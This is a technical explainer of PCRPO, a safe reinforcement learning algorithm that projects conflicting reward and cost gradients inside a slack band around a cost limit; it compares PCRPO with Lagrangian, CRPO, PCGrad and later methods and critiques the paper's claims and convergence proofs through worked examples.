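# PCRPO: balancing reward and safety by gradient manipulation in constrained reinforcement learning

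## What problem does PCRPO address?

Projection constraint-rectified policy optimization (PCRPO) is an algorithm for training an artificial agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of some safety cost under a fixed limit. Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). PCRPO addresses a common problem in safe reinforcement learning, which is that the change to the agent that would raise reward fastest often raises the safety cost as well.

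### Reward, cost and the limit

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is a neural network that maps a state to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the network's parameters, w.

Take a simulated robot that learns to walk. If its reward grows with the ground it covers, training will push it to run as fast as its joints allow. A designer who wants it to respect a speed limit can add a second signal, a cost of 1 for every time step above the limit and 0 for every other step. Gu and colleagues use a cost of this kind in their own tests. The task is now a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

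maximize V_r(w) subject to V_c(w) ≤ b

V_r is the expected total reward, the average over many runs of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. V_c is the same average for cost, and b is the limit on V_c. Ignoring γ, b = 40 lets the robot speed for 40 steps per run on average. Because the constraint applies only to the average, a run with 80 speeding steps is acceptable if another has none.

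Training proceeds by small steps in w, and the policy gradient supplies their direction. To estimate it, one lets the robot act, finds for each action the change in w that would have made that action more probable, weights each change by the reward to be expected after the action, and averages. Actions that lead to high reward thus become more likely. Up to a constant factor,

g_r = E[Q_r(s, a) ∇ log π_w(a|s)]

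where π_w(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q_r(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking it. This vector, the reward gradient, is the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The same recipe applied to costs yields ∇V_c, the direction that raises expected cost fastest. Since cost ought to fall, the cost gradient here carries a minus sign: g_c = −∇V_c. Both g_r and g_c then point toward improvement. Some papers define g_c without the minus, which flips the sign of every comparison between the two vectors.

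### Lagrangian methods and their slow multiplier

Most work on this problem turns the limit into a price. A Lagrangian method, also called primal-dual, replaces the constrained problem with the function

L(w, λ) = V_r(w) − λ(V_c(w) − b), with λ ≥ 0

in which the multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost is worth. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the method learns it alongside the policy by alternating two updates. The policy step moves w uphill on L, along g_r + λg_c. The multiplier step moves λ downhill on L. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(V_c − b), so a downhill step of size β is

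λ ← max(0, λ + β(V_c − b))

and λ rises when the cost exceeds b and falls when the cost is below it. Gu and colleagues print this step with the opposite sign. Taken literally, their version would make speeding cheaper the more the robot sped, so it must be a slip.

The multiplier responds late because each step adds the current excess to a running total. In an invented example, λ starts at 0, β = 0.05, and the robot's expected cost over six updates is 60, 55, 48, 41, 36 and 32, against a limit of 40. The multiplier goes to 1.00, 1.75, 2.15, 2.20, 2.00 and 1.60. It is smallest when the violation is largest, and it peaks at about the time the cost crosses the limit. At a cost of 36 the robot is within the limit, but a weight of 2 still pushes the cost down and sacrifices reward to do so. It takes a run of safe updates to lower λ substantially, and the cost can then rise again.

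Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this pattern as integral control, the engineer's term for a controller that reacts to accumulated error. In one of their runs the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The mathematics behind it goes back to an analysis by Platt and Barr in 1988. Treat the two updates as continuous motion, take the constraint as an equality, differentiate the motion of w once more in time and substitute the multiplier step. The result is

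ẅ + Aẇ + β(V_c − b)∇V_c = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring. The last term pulls the policy back toward the limit, and A, a matrix built from the curvature of reward and cost, plays the part of friction. When A is positive definite the motion settles on the limit, though it may swing across it several times first, and β affects both the frequency of the swings and the time they take to die out. A neural network offers no assurance that A has this property. Stooke and colleagues damp the motion by adding terms for the present excess and for its trend, which helps but brings further coefficients to set.

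Updating the multiplier λ faster does not remove the difficulty. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers holding the policy fixed and solving for the best λ between 0 and some maximum. The answer is 0 whenever the cost is under the limit and the maximum whenever it is over. Gradual updates therefore lag, while solving exactly makes λ jump between the two extremes. To fix this, the paper modifies the objective so that the best λ varies continuously. Researchers were still proposing such changes in late 2026, which suggests that the instability is hard to fix.

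Even so, Lagrangian methods add little complexity to an ordinary training algorithm, and under suitable assumptions they converge to an optimal policy that respects the limit. The proofs rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so the policy may violate the limit many times during training. Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots among hazards, where simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as or better than constrained policy optimization (CPO), a more elaborate method that solves a small constrained problem at each update.

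### CRPO's hard switch

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) removed the multiplier. Its method, constraint-rectified policy optimization, is primal, meaning that it works on reward and cost directly. Each round, the algorithm estimates the current policy's expected cost. If the estimate is at most b + η, where η is a small tolerance, it takes one step to raise reward. Otherwise it takes one step to lower cost and ignores reward. When a problem has several limits, the cost step can address any one that the policy violates. Both kinds of step can use any standard policy-optimization method.

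CRPO switches immediately. At a cost of 36 in the example above, it would already be working on reward, while the Lagrangian method would still be penalizing cost with a multiplier of 2. CRPO also has less to tune, since it has no multiplier that needs a starting value and step size, and Xu and colleagues found that its performance held up over a wide range of η.

CRPO has no intermediate update for policies near the cost limit. Suppose the limit b is 40, ignoring the tolerance. At a cost of 38, the algorithm takes a reward step, which makes the robot move faster and raises the cost to 43. A cost step then lowers it to 39, a reward step raises it to 42, and another cost step lowers it to 38. After four updates, the cost is back where it started, and each cost step may have undone part of the previous step's reward gain. Noise makes this worse because the cost is estimated from a finite sample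 of runs, so the estimate for a policy whose true cost is 40 will fall above or below the limit by chance. This oscillation is Gu and colleagues' main criticism of CRPO. Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026) repeat the criticism in *CAPO*, a two-page student abstract, but their experiment compares their own method with CPO, so it does not measure how much CRPO loses.

This oscillation need not prevent convergence. CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those whose estimated cost passed the check, so it can discard the policies that failed, and Xu and colleagues prove convergence under their assumptions. The main objection to the hard switch is that it wastes updates, which depends on reward steps raising the cost. If the robot could cover more ground by taking longer strides at a legal speed, a reward step would not change the cost and the policy would not oscillate.

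### Gradient conflict and gradient surgery

The angle between the two gradients determines whether a reward step raises the cost. A small step of size α along a vector v changes expected reward by about α⟨g_r, v⟩ and lowers expected cost by about α⟨g_c, v⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. A pure reward step (v = g_r) therefore lowers cost if ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is positive and raises it if ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is negative. The negative case, where the angle is more than 90 degrees, is called gradient conflict.

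The tool that PCRPO applies to it comes from multi-task learning, where one network trains on several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, published in 2020, proposed a procedure named PCGrad, for "projecting conflicting gradients". It starts with a copy of each task's gradient and goes through the other tasks in random order. Wherever the copy has a negative inner product with another task's original gradient, PCGrad subtracts the component along that gradient. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. The update is the sum of the resulting vectors. For reward and cost in conflict, this comes to

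g_r′ = g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

g_c′ = g_c − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

and a step along g_r′ + g_c′. Gu and colleagues describe PCGrad as projecting only one of the two gradients, but the loop in the original algorithm covers every task, so both change.

A two-parameter network can show the effect. Let g_r = (4, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4, so they conflict. Their plain sum is (3, 1), whose inner product with g_c is −2, so the cost rises because the reward gradient is larger. Projection gives g_r′ = (2, 2) and g_c′ = (0, 1), which sum to (2, 3). The inner products of this sum with g_r and g_c are 8 and 1, so a small enough step improves both reward and cost. In general, if φ is the angle between two conflicting gradients, the inner products of the projected sum with g_r and g_c are ‖g_r‖² sin²φ and ‖g_c‖² sin²φ, and neither can be negative. The guarantee doesn't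 extend to larger steps, because the gradients change along the way.

Tianhe Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between gradients is harmful when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is strong, because a step then improves the dominant task less than the gradients indicate and harms the other task more. They added that conflict alone does no harm, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for minimizing the sum of the losses.

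PCGrad needs to be modified for a CMDP because it treats its tasks as equals, whereas lowering cost in a CMDP has no value once the limit is met. Both projected gradients also vanish at φ = 180 degrees, which stops the update. This is a possible failure in multi-task learning, but in a CMDP the gradients also normally oppose each other at the solution. At the best policy on the limit, g_r = −λg_c for some positive λ, so no small change can raise reward without raising cost. The same opposition can occur at a cost of 60 or of 10, where stopping would be a mistake. Projection therefore needs an additional rule that depends on the cost itself.

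Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They describe gradient conflict in the same way, but with the opposite sign for g_c, and group PCRPO with other "gradient-manipulation methods". They object to these methods because two policies can have similar gradients but be at very different distances from the limit. The objection holds for PCGrad but only partly for PCRPO, because PCRPO applies projection within a slack band, a range of costs around b. Its update still has no separate term that grows with the distance from the limit.

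### Was the problem new?

Gu and colleagues list as their contributions an analysis of the conflict between reward and safety gradients, a "soft switching" method with a convergence analysis, and a set of test tasks named Safety-MuJoCo. In their introduction, they also call the problem novel and write that earlier methods ignore gradient conflict.

That last claim is wrong, because a paper at the previous year's AAAI conference had already taken this approach. *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, treated reward and cost as two objectives whose gradients can "disagree" in direction. It started from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. When both weights are positive, a small step along that vector improves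 reward and cost by equal amounts. Zhou and colleagues found two faults in MGDA. The vector leans toward the shorter gradient, which usually belongs to the objective that is already better optimized. MGDA also never gives up reward to reduce cost, so it can stop at a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

Their algorithm, gradient-adaptive constrained policy optimization (GCPO), corrects each fault. It divides each gradient by its squared length before computing the weights, which shifts weight toward the objective with the longer gradient. It also caps the weight on reward, and tightens the cap when the cost is not improving enough. GCPO was the only method compared that finished under the cost limit of 25 on all six Safety Gym tasks, while plain MGDA did so on two. They also anticipated the complaint about CRPO, though without naming it. They argued that optimizing cost alone after a violation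 can make an agent too cautious to explore, and that it sacrifices reward needlessly when the two objectives don't conflict.

The competition between reward and cost gradients was therefore a known problem in constrained reinforcement learning by 2023. Gu and colleagues knew of the earlier paper, since they cite it as a source for a Lagrangian baseline, but they do not discuss its treatment of the gradients. Their claim to a new method is better supported, because GCPO reweights the two gradients and does not use PCGrad's projection or a band of costs around the limit that determines when to improve reward, cost or both.

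## How does PCRPO update a policy?

Like CRPO, PCRPO estimates the cost at every iteration and uses the estimate to choose the update. Near the cost limit, PCRPO aims to increase reward and reduce cost in the same step, whereas CRPO updates for only one of them.

### One training iteration

In each iteration, the robot first acts under its current policy for a number of runs while the algorithm records the states, actions, rewards and costs. From these data, the algorithm estimates the expected total cost V_c, as well as Q_r and its counterpart for cost, Q_c. It then uses Q_r and Q_c to compute the gradients g_r and g_c.

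The algorithm then compares V_c with the slack band, which runs from b + h⁻ to b + h⁺. For SafetyWalker, a simulated walking robot, Gu and colleagues set b = 40, h⁺ = 5 and h⁻ = −5. The band therefore covers costs from 35 to 45, and the update depends on where the estimate falls:

- Above 45, PCRPO follows g_c and ignores reward.
- From 35 to 45, it improves reward and cost together.
- Below 35, it follows g_r and ignores cost.

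Suppose the estimated cost over four iterations is 52, 44, 38 and 33. CRPO, ignoring its tolerance, would take two cost steps and then two reward steps. PCRPO takes a cost step at 52, joint steps at 44 and 38, and a reward step at 33. Gu and colleagues call this soft switching. It works only if the band is wide compared with the change in cost from one step to the next. If the cost falls from 47 to 34 in a single step, it skips the band, and PCRPO switches as abruptly as CRPO.

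Once the algorithm has a direction, it must decide how far to move. The data came from the old policy, so the gradients are reliable only for policies that behave much like it. The length of the change in w is a poor guide to this, because a small change in some parameters can alter the robot's behavior a great deal. PCRPO therefore limits the change in behavior itself, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies. In a state s this is

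D_KL = Σ_a π_old(a|s) log(π_old(a|s) / π_new(a|s))

which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. The limit applies to the average over the states that the robot visits. Typical limits are 0.01 to 0.02, according to Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, which presents a later algorithm for the same problem. In a state with two equally likely actions, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to raising the probability of one of them from 0.50 to about 0.57.

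Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set out the usual way to compute such a step. For a small parameter change Δ, the divergence is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. The task is to make ⟨g, Δ⟩ as large as possible while ½ΔᵀFΔ stays at or below the limit δ. Its solution is

Δ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) F⁻¹g

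If g doubles in length, Δ stays the same, so only the direction of g matters. F⁻¹ also turns the step somewhat away from g. The examples below compare the vectors before this correction.

### The joint update

Inside the band, PCRPO first checks whether the two gradients conflict. If ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is zero or positive, it takes their average:

g = ½(g_r + g_c)

If the inner product is negative, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other, and averages what remains:

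g = ½(g_r′ + g_c′)

where g_r′ and g_c′ follow the projection formulas of the previous section.

For example, the reward gradient might be g_r = (1, 0) and the cost gradient g_c = (−4, 3), which is five times as long. Their inner product is −4, and the angle between them is about 143 degrees. Their plain average is (−1.5, 1.5), whose inner product with g_r is −1.5, so a step along it would lower reward.

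Suppose the gradient that raises reward, g_r, is (1, 0) and the gradient that lowers cost, g_c, is (−4, 3). PCRPO projects each gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other. It adds 4/25 of g_c to g_r, which gives (0.36, 0.48), and adds 4 times g_r to g_c, which gives (0, 3). It then averages the two results to get (0.18, 1.74). This average has positive inner products with both g_r (0.18) and g_c (4.5), so a small enough step along it raises reward and lowers cost.

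Weighting the original gradients differently could also have avoided the loss of reward, but only a narrow range of weights would have worked. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) derives a formula for this range when two gradients conflict. In this example, the formula requires a weight on g_r between 0.80 and about 0.86, with the remainder on g_c. A smaller weight on g_r lowers reward, and a larger one raises cost. The range shifts as the gradients change during training, so weights that work in one iteration may fail in the next. The paper also shows that after projection, any two positive weights work unless the original gradients are exactly opposed. The weights then determine only how the improvement is divided between reward and cost.

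### Is this different from PCGrad?

For one reward and one cost, PCRPO's joint update points in the same direction as PCGrad's. In PCGrad, Tianhe Yu and colleagues add the two gradients, first projecting them if they conflict. PCRPO divides the same sum by two. This division doesn't affect a step of the kind described above, because the KL limit sets the step's length.

Wagner and colleagues describe PCRPO's update as a projection of each gradient onto the normal plane of the other. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes PCGrad as projecting each task's gradient before combining them, so these descriptions show no geometric difference between the two methods. The 2021 paper also notes that PCGrad's random ordering of tasks is important in practice, but with two objectives each gradient has only one other to be projected against, so there is no order to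 choose.

PCGrad projects each task's gradient, whereas Gu and colleagues, as noted earlier, describe it as projecting only one. The difference is important because, in the example above, projecting g_r alone and adding the unchanged g_c gives (−3.64, 3.48), which lowers reward. Lim and Yoo describe PCGrad correctly, but they still credit Gu and colleagues with finding a limitation of it, that its update can oppose the original cost gradient.

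PCRPO adds a rule for when to use PCGrad. It makes the joint update only inside the slack band and follows a single gradient everywhere else.

### Choosing the slack

The two slack values need not be the same size. Setting each of them to zero or infinity gives four extreme versions of the algorithm:

| h⁺ | h⁻ | Cost above b | Cost below b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cost only | reward only |
| ∞ | 0 | both | reward only |
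| 0 | −∞ | cost only | both |
| ∞ | −∞ | both | both |

The first row is CRPO's hard switch without CRPO's tolerance. With h⁺ infinite and h⁻ zero, the algorithm keeps optimizing reward however badly the policy violates the limit. With h⁺ zero and h⁻ infinite, it keeps reducing cost however safe the policy already is. In the last row, the limit has no effect and the algorithm becomes PCGrad.

The table follows the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. Relative to the pseudocode, the main text swaps the behaviors of two of the extreme settings, which it calls Case one and Case two. The paper's account of its slack experiments agrees with the pseudocode, so the error is more likely to be in the main text. Implementing PCRPO from the main text alone could produce a much more or much less cautious algorithm than intended.

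The lower edge of the band also affects where training settles. To a first approximation, a joint step never raises cost and usually lowers it. If a policy enters the band with a cost of 44, its cost will therefore tend to fall past the limit of 40 until it drops below 35. Reward steps then push the cost back up if reward and cost conflict. With accurate estimates and small steps, the cost should hover around 35, about five units below the limit, unless the two gradients become exactly opposed first and the joint step vanishes.

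A policy that stays below the safety limit may be giving up reward. Fan and colleagues prove that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, if every policy that would be best without the limit exceeds it, then the best policy that obeys the limit reaches it exactly. This is the usual situation in safe reinforcement learning, since otherwise a policy could obey the limit without losing any reward. The proof mixes the behavior of a policy below the limit with that of a higher-reward policy above it. If the mixture contains little enough of the second policy, it still obeys the limit and gets more reward than the first, so the first cannot have been the best.

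One remedy is to shrink the band as training proceeds. Early on, a wide band gives the policy many joint updates. Later, a narrow one brings both edges close to b. Gu and colleagues write that the slack decreases gradually to zero, but they print the rule as

h ← h − h/T

If T is the number of training steps, this rule does not reduce the slack to zero by the end of training. Each step multiplies the slack by 1 − 1/T, so after T steps a fraction (1 − 1/T)ᵀ remains, which is close to 1/e, or 37%, for large T. With T = 500 and initial slack values of 5 and −5, the band ends at roughly 38.2 to 41.8. Reducing the slack to 1% of its initial size would take about 4.6T steps.

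The h in the fraction may be meant as the initial slack, h₀. The rule would then be h ← h − h₀/T, which subtracts the same amount each step and reaches zero after T steps. PCRPO would then become CRPO, and a noisy cost estimate could again make it switch back and forth between reward and cost. The printed rule avoids this by keeping some of the band, but it approaches the limit less exactly.

A cost limit of zero, which suits a robot that must never hit a person, removes the reward-only zone. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can have a cost below b + h⁻ when h⁻ is −5. When a policy's cost is above h⁺, PCRPO takes only cost-reducing steps. Wagner and colleagues argue that when violations are frequent or hard to eliminate, methods of this kind concentrate almost entirely on cost and perform their task poorly. They count PCRPO's way of combining gradients among "simple heuristics". Their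 own method requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the KL limit, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward.

### Several constraints

A robot may have to limit both its energy use and its speed. Gu and colleagues handle multiple constraints as CRPO does, by working on the cost of any one constraint that the policy violates.

This keeps each update as simple as it is with a single cost, because PCRPO never combines more than two gradients. However, the projection protects only the reward and the chosen cost. Suppose the robot can obey the speed limit by braking hard, which uses more energy. A step that reduces speeding may then raise energy use, and PCRPO will respond only when energy use becomes the chosen violation. The algorithm could alternate between the two costs, much as CRPO alternates between reward and cost. Fan and colleagues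 mention a method, GradS, that extends gradient manipulation to several constraints. Hao and colleagues describe it as handling interactions among the constraints' gradients.

### Should the weights depend on the cost?

Within the band, PCRPO gives reward and cost equal weight, so a policy with a cost of 36, which is safely under the limit, gets the same kind of update as one with a cost of 44, which violates it. Lim and Yoo object that such fixed weights ignore how near the agent is to the limit, and that the slack values are extra settings that someone has to tune for every environment.

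Their algorithm, KFCPO, replaces the zones with weights that vary smoothly with the average cost C of a run:

w_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − mb)))

w_r = 1 − w_c

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The setting m, between 0 and 1, places the midpoint below the limit, and k determines how steep the curve is. With the invented values k = 0.5 and m = 0.9, and a limit of 40, the midpoint is 36. The weight on cost is about 0.05 at a cost of 30, 0.50 at 36, 0.88 at 40 and 0.99 at 45. The update therefore shifts gradually toward safety, starting before the policy exceeds the limit.

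The first objection is accurate but incomplete, since PCRPO does respond to the distance from the limit, though only by moving from one zone to another. The second objection also applies to KFCPO, which replaces the two slack values with two other settings, k and m. The slack values are arguably easier to choose because they are in units of cost. The effect of k = 0.5 is harder to picture than that of h⁺ = 5, which lets reward continue to count until the robot exceeds its limit by five speeding steps per run.

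KFCPO also loses part of the benefit of PCRPO's projection. When the gradients conflict, it projects only the cost gradient, so its update is w_r g_r + w_c g_c′. With g_r = (1, 0), g_c = (−4, 3) and a weight of 0.9 on reward, the update is (0.9, 0.3). Its inner product with g_c is −2.7, so the step raises cost. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that this can happen and accept it because reward has a large weight only when the policy is well within its limit. This is reasonable, and PCRPO itself ignores cost altogether below the band. Closer to the limit, though, KFCPO relies on its weights to keep the remaining conflict with the cost gradient small, whereas PCRPO's projection removes it.

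Fan and colleagues bring in the distance more directly. Their boundary-seeking method always projects the reward gradient so that, to a first approximation, it leaves the cost unchanged, and then adds a separate correction. With g_c pointing toward lower cost, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

g = g_r′ + η(V_c − b) g_c / ‖g_c‖

where η sets the strength of the correction. At a cost of 44 the second term pushes the cost down, and at 36 it pushes the cost up by an equal amount. PCRPO's joint update would lower the cost in both cases. The boundary-seeking rule therefore aims at the limit itself, but it will also make a safe policy less safe when this brings no reward.

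Another drawback of equal weights is that they make the update depend on the units of reward and cost. In the example with g_r = (1, 0), the joint update (0.18, 1.74) is almost perpendicular to the reward gradient because the cost gradient is so much longer. If the designer multiplies every reward by 10, the robot's task stays the same, but g_r becomes (10, 0) and the joint update becomes (1.8, 3.9), which favors reward far more.

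Hao and colleagues correct this by weighting each projected gradient in inverse proportion to the length of the original gradient. In the example, the weights are 5/6 for reward and 1/6 for cost, and the update is (0.3, 0.9). Multiplying the rewards by 10 doesn't change the update's direction. The weights require no extra setting, but the algorithm needs a threshold to decide when the gradients are almost exactly opposed, in which case it follows the safety gradient alone.

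There are still reasons to use equal weights in PCRPO. The projected gradients oppose neither objective under any positive weights, so a poor choice of weights slows progress on one objective but does not reverse it. Constant weights are also less sensitive to noise in the cost estimate. If a policy's true cost is 40 and the estimate varies between 37 and 43, PCRPO makes a joint update every time. Under the sigmoid above, an error of three units from the midpoint moves the weight on cost to 0.18 or 0.82, depending on its direction. Noise affects PCRPO mainly when the cost is near an edge of its band.

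The published experiments do not show which weights are best. Lim and Yoo compare KFCPO with six other algorithms, but not with PCRPO, and KFCPO also uses a different optimizer. Hao and colleagues do test PCRPO, but their algorithm replaces the expected cost with a learned measure of future risk, so a difference in results could come from either that measure or the weights.

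## What do the proofs guarantee?

According to its abstract, *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a convergence analysis. The paper contains an argument about the length of the projected update, which fails in general, and two theorems about the progress made by a joint step. The theorems hold, but they concern reward minus cost, whereas the objective in a CMDP is to maximize reward subject to limits on cost. A later paper, which shares four authors with this one, gives a convergence rate for the constrained problem itself.

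### Is a longer update a better one?

Gu, Sel and colleagues argue that projection helps under conflict because the projected average is longer than the plain average. For gradients of equal length, it is. If φ is the angle between them, the projection formulas give

g_r′ + g_c′ = (1 − cos φ)(g_r + g_c)

and since cos φ is negative under conflict, the factor exceeds 1. But the equation also shows that projection has not changed the direction. The sum of two equally long gradients lies halfway between them and opposes neither, so projection has nothing to correct. The extra length makes no difference either once the KL limit sets the size of the step.

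The claim can be false when the gradients differ in length. In the running example, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−4, 3), the projected average (0.18, 1.74) has length 1.75, while the plain average (−1.5, 1.5) has length 2.12. At this angle, about 143 degrees, projection lengthens the average only if the longer gradient is less than about 3.1 times as long as the shorter one. Closer to 180 degrees, even a small difference in length makes the claim false.

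Projection is still the right choice in the example, because the longer vector lowers reward. What matters is direction. As noted earlier, the joint update g opposes neither gradient. This follows because g_r′ is perpendicular to g_c, and g_c′ to g_r:

⟨g, g_r⟩ = ½⟨g_r′, g_r⟩ = ½‖g_r‖² sin²φ ≥ 0

⟨g, g_c⟩ = ½⟨g_c′, g_c⟩ = ½‖g_c‖² sin²φ ≥ 0

These are first-order results, so the size of the step matters too.

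### The theorems bound reward minus cost

Theorems B.1 and B.2, in the paper's appendix, assume smoothness. A function f is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. A step ηg then raises f by at least

η⟨∇f, g⟩ − ½Lη²‖g‖²

The first term is the gain that the gradient predicts, and the second is the most that curvature can take away. The theorems apply this to a function whose gradient is g_r + g_c. Because g_c = −∇V_c, that function is V_r − V_c, reward minus cost. For any η up to 1/L, a joint step under conflict raises it by at least

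η sin²φ (3‖g_r‖² + 3‖g_c‖² + 2‖g_r‖‖g_c‖ cos φ) / 8

The bracket is always positive because its negative last term is too small to outweigh the other two. In the example, the bound is 3.15η.

A rise in reward minus cost can hide a fall in reward. Suppose that, near a policy with parameters (0, 0),

V_r = w₁ − ½L(w₁² + w₂²) and V_c = 40 + 4w₁ − 3w₂

These functions have the same gradients as the example. With η = 1/L, the largest step the theorems allow, cost falls by 4.5/L and reward falls by 1.35/L. Reward minus cost rises by 3.15/L, as the bound requires, even though the robot gets worse at its task.

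Applying the smoothness inequality to V_r alone, with the same L, shows how small the step must be to guarantee a rise in reward:

η < 4‖g_r‖² / (L‖g_r − g_c‖²)

In the example, the limit for reward is 4/(34L), or about 0.12/L, and the limit for cost is about 2.9/L, so only reward is at risk. If the gradients have equal length and are not exactly opposed, both limits exceed 1/L, and the paper's step size protects both objectives. The risk comes from gradients of unequal length. If the cost gradient is ten times as long as the reward gradient, the limit for reward drops below 0.04/L.

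Reward minus cost is also the wrong target for a constrained problem. It subtracts one unit of reward for each unit of cost, whether the policy's cost is 10 or 60, and does not depend on the limit b. This amounts to a Lagrangian with its multiplier fixed at 1. At the best policy on the limit, g_r = −λg_c, so the gradient of reward minus cost is (1 − λ)g_c. Unless λ equals 1, a small change to that policy would still increase reward minus cost.

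The function also does not have to rise throughout training. Below the slack band, PCRPO follows g_r alone, and in the example a small reward step lowers reward minus cost at a rate of 3 per unit of η. Reward steps can therefore undo the progress of joint steps. The theorems do not imply that PCRPO reaches the optimum, although Gu, Sel and colleagues conclude that it does.

### Stalling when the gradients are opposed

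The joint update and the bound both shrink to zero as φ approaches 180 degrees. Stopping there is correct at the best policy on the safety limit but not at other policies.

A two-parameter problem shows how many of these other stopping points there can be. Let V_r = −‖w − (10, 0)‖² and V_c = ‖w‖², with a cost limit of 40. Reward is highest at (10, 0) and cost is lowest at (0, 0). On the line between these points, the cost runs from 0 to 100 and the two gradients oppose each other everywhere. The best policy within the limit is at about (6.32, 0). At (6.6, 0) the cost is 43.6, which is over the limit but inside a band from 35 to 45. The joint update there is zero, so the policy would stay over the limit.

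Outside the band, PCRPO follows a single gradient, so the other gradient cannot cancel it. With exact estimates, the algorithm can therefore stall in this way only within five units of the limit. Shrinking the band during training also helps, because PCRPO resumes cost steps once the upper edge drops below 43.6.

Rescaling each step to the KL limit, however, undoes the shrinkage. When the gradients are nearly 180 degrees apart, the algorithm then takes a full-sized step almost perpendicular to both. Ignoring the F⁻¹ correction, if the gradients are equally long and 179 degrees apart, the expected first-order reward gain is less than 1% of that from an equally long step along g_r, while the possible loss from curvature is not reduced.

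Errors in the estimated gradients also matter most here. Suppose the true angle between the gradients is 170 degrees, but sampling error rotates the estimated cost gradient by 15 degrees, past exact opposition. The projected cost gradient then points the wrong way, and if the two gradients have equal length, the joint step raises cost.

### Projecting natural gradients

The practical version of PCRPO also departs from the theorems because its steps under the KL limit use the natural gradient, F⁻¹g, in place of g. Gu, Sel and colleagues project the two natural gradients, d_r = F⁻¹g_r and d_c = F⁻¹g_c, against each other. The projected reward gradient d_r′ is perpendicular to d_c, but it would have to be perpendicular to g_c to leave the cost unchanged. F⁻¹ generally changes angles, so d_r′ generally doesn't meet that condition.

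The joint step can then lower reward, no matter how small the step is. For example, if g_r = (1, 4), g_c = (3, −16), and F is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4, the natural gradients are (1, 1) and (3, −4). Projecting and averaging them gives (2.31, −1.33), whose inner product with g_r is −3.01.

Measuring angles with F restores the guarantee. If uᵀFv replaces ⟨u, v⟩ in the projection formulas, then d_r′ᵀFd_c = 0. Since Fd_c = g_c, d_r′ is then perpendicular to g_c itself. The average becomes (3.57, −0.56), and its inner products with g_r and g_c are both positive, at 1.34 and 19.6. The change adds little computation because d_rᵀFd_c equals ⟨d_r, g_c⟩, and an algorithm that computes natural gradients already has both vectors.

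### A convergence rate for the constrained problem

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, introduced efficient safe policy optimization (ESPO), which keeps PCRPO's three zones but collects more data when the gradients conflict and less when they don't. They write that "there is no existing theoretical analysis for PCRPO", although Gu, Ding, Knoll and Jin also worked on the PCRPO paper. The statement is literally wrong, since the theorems above are an analysis, but it is fair if it means that nobody had shown that PCRPO approaches the best policy within the safety limit.

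Their Theorem 4.1 does address that question. It covers problems with a finite number of states, |S|, and actions, |A|, and a softmax policy that has a separate parameter for every state-action pair:

π_w(a|s) = exp(w(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(w(s, a′))

Let π* be the best policy that obeys the limit and π̂ the policy that the algorithm returns after T iterations. With a prescribed step size, a prescribed h⁺ and enough data to evaluate each policy, the following hold with high probability:

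V_r(π*) − E[V_r(π̂)] ≤ Õ(√(|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³T)))

E[V_c(π̂)] − V_c(π*) ≤ Õ(√(|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³T)))

The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of iterations halves both bounds, the rate already known for CRPO. Gu, Shi and colleagues write that the theorem directly gives PCRPO the same rate. The version published at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, states the theorem in the same form and for the same setting.

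The proof tracks the KL divergence from π* to the current policy. In each iteration, it bounds the policy's shortfall on the objectives being improved by the decrease in this divergence, divided by the step size, plus error terms. Summing the decreases over training leaves only the starting divergence minus the final one, so the average shortfall must shrink as T grows. Each cost-only update adds an excess of at least h⁺ to the total, which limits the number of such updates. Either at least half of the iterations give reward some weight, or the weighted average reward is already as high as that of π*.

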